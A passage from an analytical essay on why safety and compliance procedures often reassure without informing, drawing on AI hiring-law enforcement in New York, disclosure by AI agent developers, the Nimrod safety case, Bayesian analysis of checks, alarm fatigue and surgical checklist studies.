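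In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the law's first months. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. A missing report could mean that the employer was ignoring the law, had no such tool, or had concluded that its tool didn't count.

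In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's Local Law 144. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

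These counts concern employers' duties to audit, publish and notify, so they do not show whether any of the tools were biased. They do show that even procedural duties can go largely unenforced, which was one of the conditions Edelman identified. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, so employers may soon have more reason to post their reports. The first stage of Edelman's account is also visible in how the law firm DLA Piper presented the audit to employers, as a sign of increased risk and a reason to take proactive steps. The warning may well be right, but many managers will learn what the law requires mainly from such articles.

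### What agent developers disclose

Before buying an AI agent, clients can often find out which certificates its developer holds, but seldom how the agent performed in safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information up to the end of 2025 on 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

| Public information | Agents for which none was found, out of 30 |
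|---|---|
| Compliance standards such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | 5 |
| AI safety framework | 10 |
| Testing by a third party | 23 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 |

If 25 agents have a documented standard and 25 have no published safety results, at least 20 must be in both groups. By the same reasoning, at least 18 have a standard but no information on outside testing. HubSpot's agents are an example. The company lists SOC 2 among its certifications and names the firm that tested its defences against intruders, but does not publish the methods or results.

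Staufer and colleagues looked for eight items about safety and found that 66% were missing for agents that businesses use to automate their work, compared with 44% for chat assistants. One might have expected the opposite, since business customers have more bargaining power than individual chatbot subscribers. Staufer and colleagues write that developers of business agents define safety mainly as compliance and data security. The developers may do so because their customers ask about those things.

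The figures describe developers, so they do not directly show whether deployers test the agents they buy. They also count only what companies disclose, and a company may run thorough tests and keep them private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own and invited every company to correct its entry, but got substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Still, a client cannot tell whether an undisclosed test took place unless the contract gives it the right to see the results.

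### Whether more regulation can reduce control

Edelman and Power both describe procedures that can fail to improve what they are meant to improve. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and proposes that more regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI. Under this hypothesis, new rules lead the organisation to spread responsibility across legal, compliance, risk and technology departments until nobody clearly has the authority to act. It sets up committees that cannot veto anything. It also relies more on outside vendors, including vendors of compliance tools, and its extra layers of approval slow its response when something goes wrong.

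At the insurer, a specialist who could once switch off the agent might now need the AI committee, the legal department and the software supplier to agree first. Until they did, the agent would keep answering about 3,300 questions a day.

Frimpong presents the hypothesis as a conceptual framework and does not test it. A test could compare how long companies took to stop a faulty system before and after a new rule applied to them. The argument about vendors looks weakest, because most companies would rent a model rather than build one even without regulation. Some existing evidence also counts against the hypothesis. The EU AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, which should concentrate control if companies take the requirement seriously. The high rate of withdrawn agents among the best-governed companies in Sinch's survey also suggests that their procedures had not stopped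 them from acting.

### Where vague law changed practice

American employment law, the source of Edelman's theory, also offers some of the best evidence that a vague law can have real effects. Kalev and Dobbin (*Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, 2006) followed more than 800 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Some had faced discrimination lawsuits. Others held government contracts and had undergone a *compliance review*, in which federal officials examined how the employer recruited and promoted people and asked for changes. The officials could also bar an employer from government contracts.

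Both lawsuits and reviews raised the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men. Reviews from the 1970s still had an effect in the 1990s, and Kalev and Dobbin think this is because the reviews permanently changed how employers hired and promoted. Reviews that began after the Reagan administration loosened regulation in the 1980s had smaller and shorter-lived effects. Lawsuits had weaker effects than reviews, but their effects were steadier over the years. This is compatible with Krieger and colleagues' finding that a policy on paper often helped employers win, since even a lawsuit that an employer wins costs it money and damages its reputation.

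Officials did not choose workplaces for review at random. They said they targeted employers with poor records, some of which might have improved anyway. Earlier research, however, found that officials did not always pick the worst employers. Even so, the decline in the 1980s suggests that the effect of a broad legal duty depends heavily on how actively officials enforce it.

The structures were not always purely symbolic either. Edelman reports that in a national sample from 1984 to 1989, neither equal opportunity offices nor affirmative action plans significantly improved the representation of women or minorities, and the plans had a negative effect for women. But employers with such an office were more likely to start recruitment programmes, which were associated with more minority employees. An office that looked symbolic when it opened could therefore lead to something useful later. Dobbin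 and Sutton found in data from 279 organisations that federal law had led employers to create safety and antidiscrimination departments, which middle managers later defended on purely economic grounds. The departments had evidently come to serve a purpose beyond satisfying the government, though not necessarily the one the law intended.

Specific goals seem to have mattered more than general commitments. Kalev and Dobbin cite research on the late 1970s in which numerical employment goals were the only part of the contractors' programme that significantly predicted more jobs for women and minorities, even though employers never fully met them. Officials could check progress because employers reported their workforce's make-up to the government every year. Companies that deploy AI agents file no comparable report on how often the agents give wrong answers.

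## How a safety activity can reassure people without informing them

A client who cannot test an AI agent may accept a certificate instead. Managers at the organisation that earned the certificate may also wrongly believe that the work behind it showed the system to be safe. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term *probative blindness* for safety activities that give people assurance without good grounds for it. The *probative value* of a check is how much its result should change a reasonable person's belief that a system is safe. People are probatively blind when a check changes their belief more than it should.

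In a case of probative blindness, a safety analysis would have come out much the same whether or not the danger existed, so there is no warning to overrule. Everyone may act responsibly on what they have read, and the files will look fine afterwards. The Challenger disaster was different, because managers had been given true and important information. On the night before the space shuttle broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

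In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, Bishop (2014) suggested that the idea could apply to the Boeing 787. Boeing's tests had found no sign that a short circuit in one cell of the lithium battery would spread to the others, and the company estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in that many flight hours would have been about one in 20,000. American investigators later found that Boeing had not designed the battery to withstand the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a cell. The battery had passed Boeing's tests, but the tests had not reproduced the failure that mattered.

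### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military patrol plane. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an inquiry for the British government, concluded that fuel had most probably reached a very hot air pipe.

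The Nimrod already had a safety case, which should have identified this danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

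Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ's staff supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports, and the project team then accepted the safety case. Haddon-Cave believed that careful work would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

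Haddon-Cave found incompetence and cynicism, but he also found that the people involved simply assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to his summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the outcome as a documentary exercise when it should have been an analytical one.

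Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet has gone 30 years without a particular kind of disaster, the rate could still be as high as about one every ten years (the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/30 per year). The record was also partly out of date, because the air force did not permanently fit air-to-air refuelling equipment until about 1989.

The Ministry of Defence could learn almost nothing from the sign-off, because the companies and the project team would apparently have signed off a dangerous aircraft as readily as a safe one. The underlying documents were more informative, since anyone who counted the open and unclassified hazards would have learned that the analysis was unfinished. A thorough reader could have learned something useful even from a bad safety case, which is one reason it mattered that the independent adviser did not read it.

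Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" rather than abolishing them. Risk cases would be short, easy to understand and light on documents, and the organisation would write them itself, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Shorter documents would make an unfinished analysis harder to hide, but they could still lack substance.

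The Nimrod accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, because inquiries examine the safety cases that preceded disasters and not those that prevented them. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, although regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries treat them as the main confirmation that a system is safe.

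The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

### How much a result should change a belief

Let "safe" mean that fewer than 1% of an agent's answers are wrong. The probability that the agent is safe after it passes a check follows from Bayes' rule:

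P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

A test result is evidence about safety only if P(pass | safe), the probability that a safe agent passes, differs from P(pass | unsafe). If the two are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and P(safe | pass) equals P(safe), the probability assigned before the test.

Suppose the insurer's managers are 90% sure that their agent is safe, and their dashboard is green in 99% of months whether the agent is safe or not. After a green month they should still be 90% sure, because (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.9. The same is true after twelve green months, though most managers would probably feel more confident by then.

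Suppose people believe an agent is 90% likely to be safe, and they run a test that 95% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe agents would pass. If the agent passes, their belief that it is safe should rise to (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 97%.

| Check | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe agents that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
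| Good test | 95% | 30% | 97% | 39% |
| Easy test | 95% | 90% | 90% | 82% |

An evaluation can be nearly as uninformative as the dashboard. The easy test might consist of 20 questions that the engineers used while building the agent and that almost every version now answers correctly. Passing it raises the managers' confidence that the agent is safe by only half a percentage point. The good test matters most when the agent fails it, because the managers should then think the agent is more likely unsafe than safe. They gain nothing by running the test if they would launch the agent anyway.

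The share of unsafe agents that pass is the hard number to obtain. The insurer could estimate it by building ten versions with deliberate faults, such as a missing exclusion clause, and running the test on each. If three pass, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. That interval is wide, but even if 65% of unsafe agents passed, a pass would raise the managers' belief to about 93%. The bigger weakness is that the engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and the test may be worse at detecting others.

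*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing belief in a safety claim as a probability, so that developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough checking. These probabilities can be falsely precise, since a manager who wants to launch can choose 99% as the starting figure, but writing them down at least lets colleagues object to them.

### From a signal to a change

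Even an informative signal protects nobody until someone acts on it. The insurer's monitoring can stop a run of false answers about flood damage only if five conditions hold: the data reflects the error, an alert draws attention to it, someone reads the alert carefully, that person has the authority to act, and the insurer changes the agent. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect data would raise that only to 41%.

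The insurer's completion rate fails at the first step because it leaves out correctness. *The blind spot in AI safety*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, similarly criticises measures of an AI model's consistency, since a model can be consistently wrong. People also withhold information. In their talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) described field staff who said they reported only what they could not hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would find anyway. Provan blamed constant checking and criticism, which lead people to do the minimum and to behave differently when an inspector is present. *Culture follows structure*, from England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, likewise treats staff silence as a rational response to their working conditions.

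Hospital nurses who hear too many false alarms may become slower to respond, a problem clinicians call *alarm fatigue*. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, of which about 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Trained staff examined 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that on an ordinary ward they responded more slowly after two hours with many alarms that needed no action. The nurses may also have been busier in those hours, so the study cannot prove that the alarms caused the delay. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which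 ended in death.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose 1% of the insurer's 3,300 daily answers are wrong, and a model judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It will flag about 30 wrong answers and 163 right ones each day, so 85% of its alerts will be false. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 48 hours of work a day.

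A reviewer who sees so many harmless cases may start to approve everything. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, describes experts who rely on a rule such as "it's just the wind" so heavily that an object with the same message written on it could replace them. A claims specialist who approves every answer when 1% are wrong will be right 99% of the time, but her approval is no evidence that an answer is right, because she approves wrong answers just as often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated part of the mechanism by having volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the bags did.

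Many laws rely on human review of algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

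Later experiments mostly support his concern about individual reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. People may defer to advice whatever its source, in which case the insurer could get more independent verdicts by having its specialists answer a question before they see the agent's reply. It could also add known wrong answers to the queue and count how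 many the specialists approve, much as airports add fake images of weapons to luggage scans.

### Staff who know but cannot stop the work

A person who notices a problem may lack the power to stop the work. An ethnography by Provan and colleagues shows how this affects safety staff. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months about their tasks, and a researcher observed them at work for more than 240 hours. When the professionals' advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority. The researchers found no work by the professionals that was aimed at reducing risks to workers, and little use of safety research.

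Twelve people cannot represent a profession, but long observation suits this question better than a survey, in which safety staff would probably say that they prevent injuries. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an earlier interview study at an energy company, found a related conflict in how safety professionals saw themselves. They were supposed to influence colleagues through good relationships and also to exercise formal authority over them. Someone in that position might reasonably save objections for the worst cases. An AI safety lead who needs the product team's cooperation every week would face the same choice.

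Organisations can also stop an audit's findings from leading to change by limiting what the auditor may recommend. In an opinion article in *The Spectator*, Burch relays a *Sunday Times* report that the people who write national clinical audits in England are not allowed to make recommendations to the hospitals where they find problems. If that is accurate, the audits may provide excellent evidence about patient care and still do little to improve it. Other audits may find less in the first place. In a post on a New Zealand safety magazine's forum, Bateman summarises research by Ben Hutchinson which found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

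### Why organisations might keep uninformative safety work

A safety activity may be worth keeping even if it provides no evidence about how safe a system is. Rae and Provan argue that people may need safety work, the activity of managing safety, to make sense of safety in an uncertain world, even where it prevents no injuries. A risk meeting gives colleagues a shared list of dangers to talk about, and a named procedure gives them somewhere to start. Organisations also need the trust of clients and regulators to stay in business.

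In his part of the talk to inspectors, Rae gave the example of a "safety moment", a short statement about safety at the start of a meeting. He said he had never met anyone who seriously believed that safety moments made people safer. He thinks organisations hold them because the rest of the meeting will involve trading safety against other aims, and people want a few minutes in which safety comes first. Regulators have their own reason to accept indirect evidence. Rae described road crews whose own company has to phone a supervisor to find out where they are working, so an inspector can't arrive unannounced and see how they normally work.

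This is a good defence of a five-minute ritual, but a weaker one of the 26-page method statement that Provan once came across for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product, because the document takes up time that someone could spend watching the work. It also gives no reason to treat either as evidence that the work is safe. Opening board meetings with a story about a customer who received bad advice may well help the insurer's directors care about the problem, but they would still have to look at marked answers to learn how common it is.

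### Flight data as monitoring that informs

Airlines make monitoring informative by comparing flights with a standard of good performance. In *flight-data monitoring*, an airline copies the recorded data from its routine flights and uses software to find where they went outside its limits. For example, an aircraft coming in to land should be at the right speed, on the right path and descending at a steady rate by a set height, often 1,000 feet. If it isn't, the software flags the approach as unstable, even if the landing was smooth. International rules have required operators of large passenger aircraft to have such programmes since 2005.

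The programme addresses most of the weak links described above. The aircraft records the data automatically, so the evidence does not depend on pilots' willingness to report. Analysts examine individual alerts and look for patterns across thousands of flights. At many airlines, only a trusted go-between, often a pilot chosen with the union's agreement, can identify the crew and talk to them. American regulators generally promise not to use the data to punish pilots. If unstable approaches cluster at one airport, the airline can change its training or ask air traffic control to change the route.

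The insurer would find this harder to copy than it might seem, because software can look up an aircraft's correct speed but not the correct answer to a question about a borrowed car.

Feedback from flight records can change what pilots do. In a field experiment with 335 Virgin Atlantic captains, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) found that those who received monthly feedback with personal targets used fuel-saving methods more often. It is harder to show how many accidents flight-data monitoring has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better engines and navigation.

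Good information is not always enough to change behaviour. Airlines commonly tell crews to abandon an unstable landing approach and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches.

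## What hospital checklist programmes achieved, and where they failed

In the 2000s, many hospitals adopted checklists like those airline crews had long read aloud before take-off. Hospital checklists are a good test of when a safety procedure becomes substantive, because researchers can compare the forms that staff fill in with the deaths and infections that follow. Researchers have studied two checklists especially closely, one for surgery and one for inserting tubes into large veins in intensive care. In both cases, researchers reported large benefits from an early programme, but could not show that a much bigger one had the same effect.

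### The three pauses of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through the list aloud at three points. According to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*, it was meant to prevent mistakes that should never happen in surgery, make anaesthesia safer, reduce infections and improve teamwork.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm or discuss |
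|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and an anaesthetist | The patient's identity, operation and consent; the mark on the body where the surgeon will cut; allergies; a working oxygen monitor; risks of breathing trouble and heavy bleeding |
| Time out, before the first cut | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and operation; difficult steps and expected blood loss; antibiotics within the last hour; scans on display |
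| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The nurse, then the surgeon and anaesthetist too | The operation as recorded; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

The checklist could prevent harm in two ways. It can catch a forgotten step, such as when the team finds before cutting that nobody has given the antibiotic. It can also get people talking. A nurse who has introduced herself and heard the surgeon predict heavy bleeding may find it easier to speak up about a problem an hour later.

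### Four studies of deaths and complications

| Where | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Norway, two hospitals | Departments adopted in random order | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| South Carolina | 14 hospitals in a programme | 3.38% to 2.84% | Not compared |
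| South Carolina | 44 other hospitals | 3.50% to 3.71% | Not compared |

The first of these studies, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), made the checklist famous. It followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at hospitals ranging from Seattle and London to a rural district in Tanzania. Each hospital had a full-time data collector and a local leader, who learned where the hospital's practice was deficient before introducing the checklist.

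Results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist may have reduced complications. Complications fell most, from 21.4% to 5.5%, at a hospital where the share of patients given antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent. Such changes could plausibly prevent many infections.

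At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Better teamwork might explain the improvement, but so might chance, or staff taking more care because they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't affect the results, which counts against the last explanation but doesn't rule it out, since everyone knew the study was under way.

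Ontario tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

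The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out a fall of nearly half, as in the eight-hospital study, but not a reduction of 10%. If the small difference in death rates was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370 operations).

The Norwegian trial, published in 2015, had a stronger design. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals switched to the checklist at intervals of three to four weeks. If complications had been falling everywhere for some other reason, they should also have fallen in the specialties that were still waiting.

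The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 12.4% across all operations after hospitals introduced the checklist. It was 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts, but the overall figure is a fairer measure because teams may complete the checklist more often in easy cases. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance.

The trial has two other weaknesses. The operations with full checklist use included many more orthopaedic cases, which had relatively few complications, than the earlier operations did. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a large effect, but the adjusted analysis leaves out the 820 operations in which staff used the checklist partly or not at all. They also did not calculate how similar patients within a specialty were. With only five specialties, the published intervals are probably too narrow.

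All hospitals in South Carolina were invited to join the state's voluntary programme, and the 14 that took part handled about 40% of its inpatient surgery, according to Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*. They went through a twelve-step programme with Ariadne Labs, a research centre in Boston. Mathias (2017) reports that after three years their death rate was 22% lower relative to the hospitals outside the programme. This comparison comes from *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), by Haynes and other researchers.

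The comparison group shows that deaths were not falling across the state. But hospitals willing to complete a twelve-step programme may have been better managed, or improving in other ways. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, said of the South Carolina result that checklists will not reduce deaths "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

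### What staff record and what they do

When researchers observe operations, they often find that teams skip many of the checklist items that the hospital's records show as complete. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) examined 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's data showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first cut, but observers found that no team had completed every item and that the average team had completed four of 13.

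In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records.

| Part of the checklist | Items recorded as done | Items observed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

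The teams may have neglected less than the gap suggests. The reviewers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked a label got no credit. However, saying things aloud is much of the checklist's purpose. The teams had also consented to the filming, so they probably took at least as much care as usual. Half of the time-outs lasted less than about 42 seconds.

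Other studies have also found that teams often skip the checks at the end of an operation. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) found that teams at five British hospitals attempted the time out in 87% of 294 operations, but the sign out in only 9%. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 13 compliance studies, found that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time but performed the sign out less than half the time. By the time the sign out is due, the surgeon has often left and the staff are preparing for the next patient.

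What counts as compliance also varies. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found that staff had filed the form in 93% of cases but had filled in every item in only 22%. A hospital could truthfully publish either figure as its compliance rate. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, found that the facilities' own estimate of completeness was 81%, while an audit of patients' charts gave 60.8%.

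Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, studied why nurses at a large Canadian teaching hospital record checks that nobody has made. The researchers watched 51 operations and questioned nurses who were filling in the records. Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon made the first cut. The final discussion rarely took place, but its box was always ticked on the screens nurses showed the researchers.

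The nurses had understandable reasons for answering "yes". The hospital wanted 100% of charts complete, and the form highlighted "yes" in red as the answer that would complete the chart. An empty box came back as an error, sometimes three weeks later, and not always to the nurse who had been in the room. By then the nurse who received it couldn't remember the operation and didn't expect a useful answer from the surgeon. Nurses could technically answer "no", but most did not see it as a real option. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and in the 51 operations none paused to make sure the nurse could keep track.

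The hospital had to report its compliance rate to the provincial health ministry, which used it in funding decisions, and at the time nobody audited the figure. A clerical target, a software design and a steep hierarchy were enough to produce false records, even if no manager wanted to deceive anyone. The observations date from 2017 to 2019, so they don't establish what happened in Ontario in 2010. But for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, most of whom had used the checklist for a year or less. The interviewees also described inconsistent use and records that wrongly showed the checklist as complete.

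### What ticked boxes can detect

The Copenhagen figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a tick indicates that staff performed an item. Suppose that staff ticked every item they performed. Out of 100 items, they performed 47 and ticked 89, so they also ticked 42 of the 53 they had skipped. A tick would then raise the probability that they had performed an item only from 47% to 53% (47/89), making it very weak evidence.

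An empty box is much more informative because, on the same assumption, it means that the team skipped the item. The children's hospital had no empty boxes, so a tick left the probability unchanged at about 31% (4/13). A 100% target with consequences for missing it therefore tends to remove the most useful information in the record. The hospital RMH published rates between 99.8% and 100% for every half-year from 2016 to mid-2019. Its teams may have been that thorough, but the rates would look much the same if they weren't.

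A mandate that relies on such records can detect hospitals that never introduced the form or don't keep their paperwork, but it can't rank those that report nearly 100% compliance and would miss most improvements. Later efforts at the children's hospital raised adherence from 30% to 96%, which the records couldn't show because recorded compliance was already 100%.

The records also can't explain a disappointing result like Ontario's. Teams may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations, which is policy-practice decoupling, and better implementation might then save lives. But if they held the conversations and patients fared no better, the problem was means-ends decoupling, and stricter enforcement would waste time. The compliance rate would be close to 100% in either case, so hospitals needed to observe a sample of operations to tell which had happened.

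### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care patients often need a *central venous catheter*, a tube that delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood. Researchers count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, a catheter-day being one day that one patient has a catheter in place.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme at 103 intensive care units in Michigan. Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with a sterile drape, wear sterile clothing, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. A checklist covered these steps, and in non-emergencies staff stopped a doctor who skipped one.

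The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections in a given quarter. The fall in the average is stronger evidence than the zero median, because a unit with 500 catheter-days in a quarter and a true rate of 1.4 would average 0.7 infections and report none about half the time by chance. However, the study had no comparison group and did not measure how often doctors followed each step.

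England then tried to reproduce the result in more than 200 units through the "Matching Michigan" programme. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 in 20 months, almost exactly matching Michigan's result. But it is hard to credit the programme with the fall. Hospitals joined in groups at different times, and the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in infection control, which English hospitals had been working on for years under government pressure.

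Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 intensive care units, 17 of them in the programme. They found that the programme's effect varied greatly between units. Many staff thought they already followed the practices it promoted, and some saw it as one more government campaign. An English unit that already washed, draped and disinfected properly had little to gain from the programme.

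The infection figures were also less comparable than they looked. *What Counts?* (2012), a study by Dixon-Woods and others of how English units collected their data, found little sign of deliberate manipulation, but units differed in how they applied the definition of an infection and in how readily they sent blood samples to the laboratory. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections, even if its staff are honest. Outcome data are therefore more informative than ticked boxes only if units collect them in the same way.

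### Why the results differ

Weak implementation is the most popular explanation for the disappointing results, and several studies support it. In Norway, the reported rates imply that complications occurred in about 15% of operations where staff used the checklist partially or not at all, compared with 11.5% where they used it fully. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites a Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues, which found that patients' odds of dying were 56% lower than before the checklist was introduced if staff had completed it, but no lower if they had left it incomplete.

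Such comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. A team treating a patient who is bleeding heavily has less time for the form, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019), Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues returned to the trial and found that the checklist led staff to give antibiotics before the first cut more often and to warm more patients during surgery. This is better evidence, because it identifies steps through which the checklist could have prevented infections.

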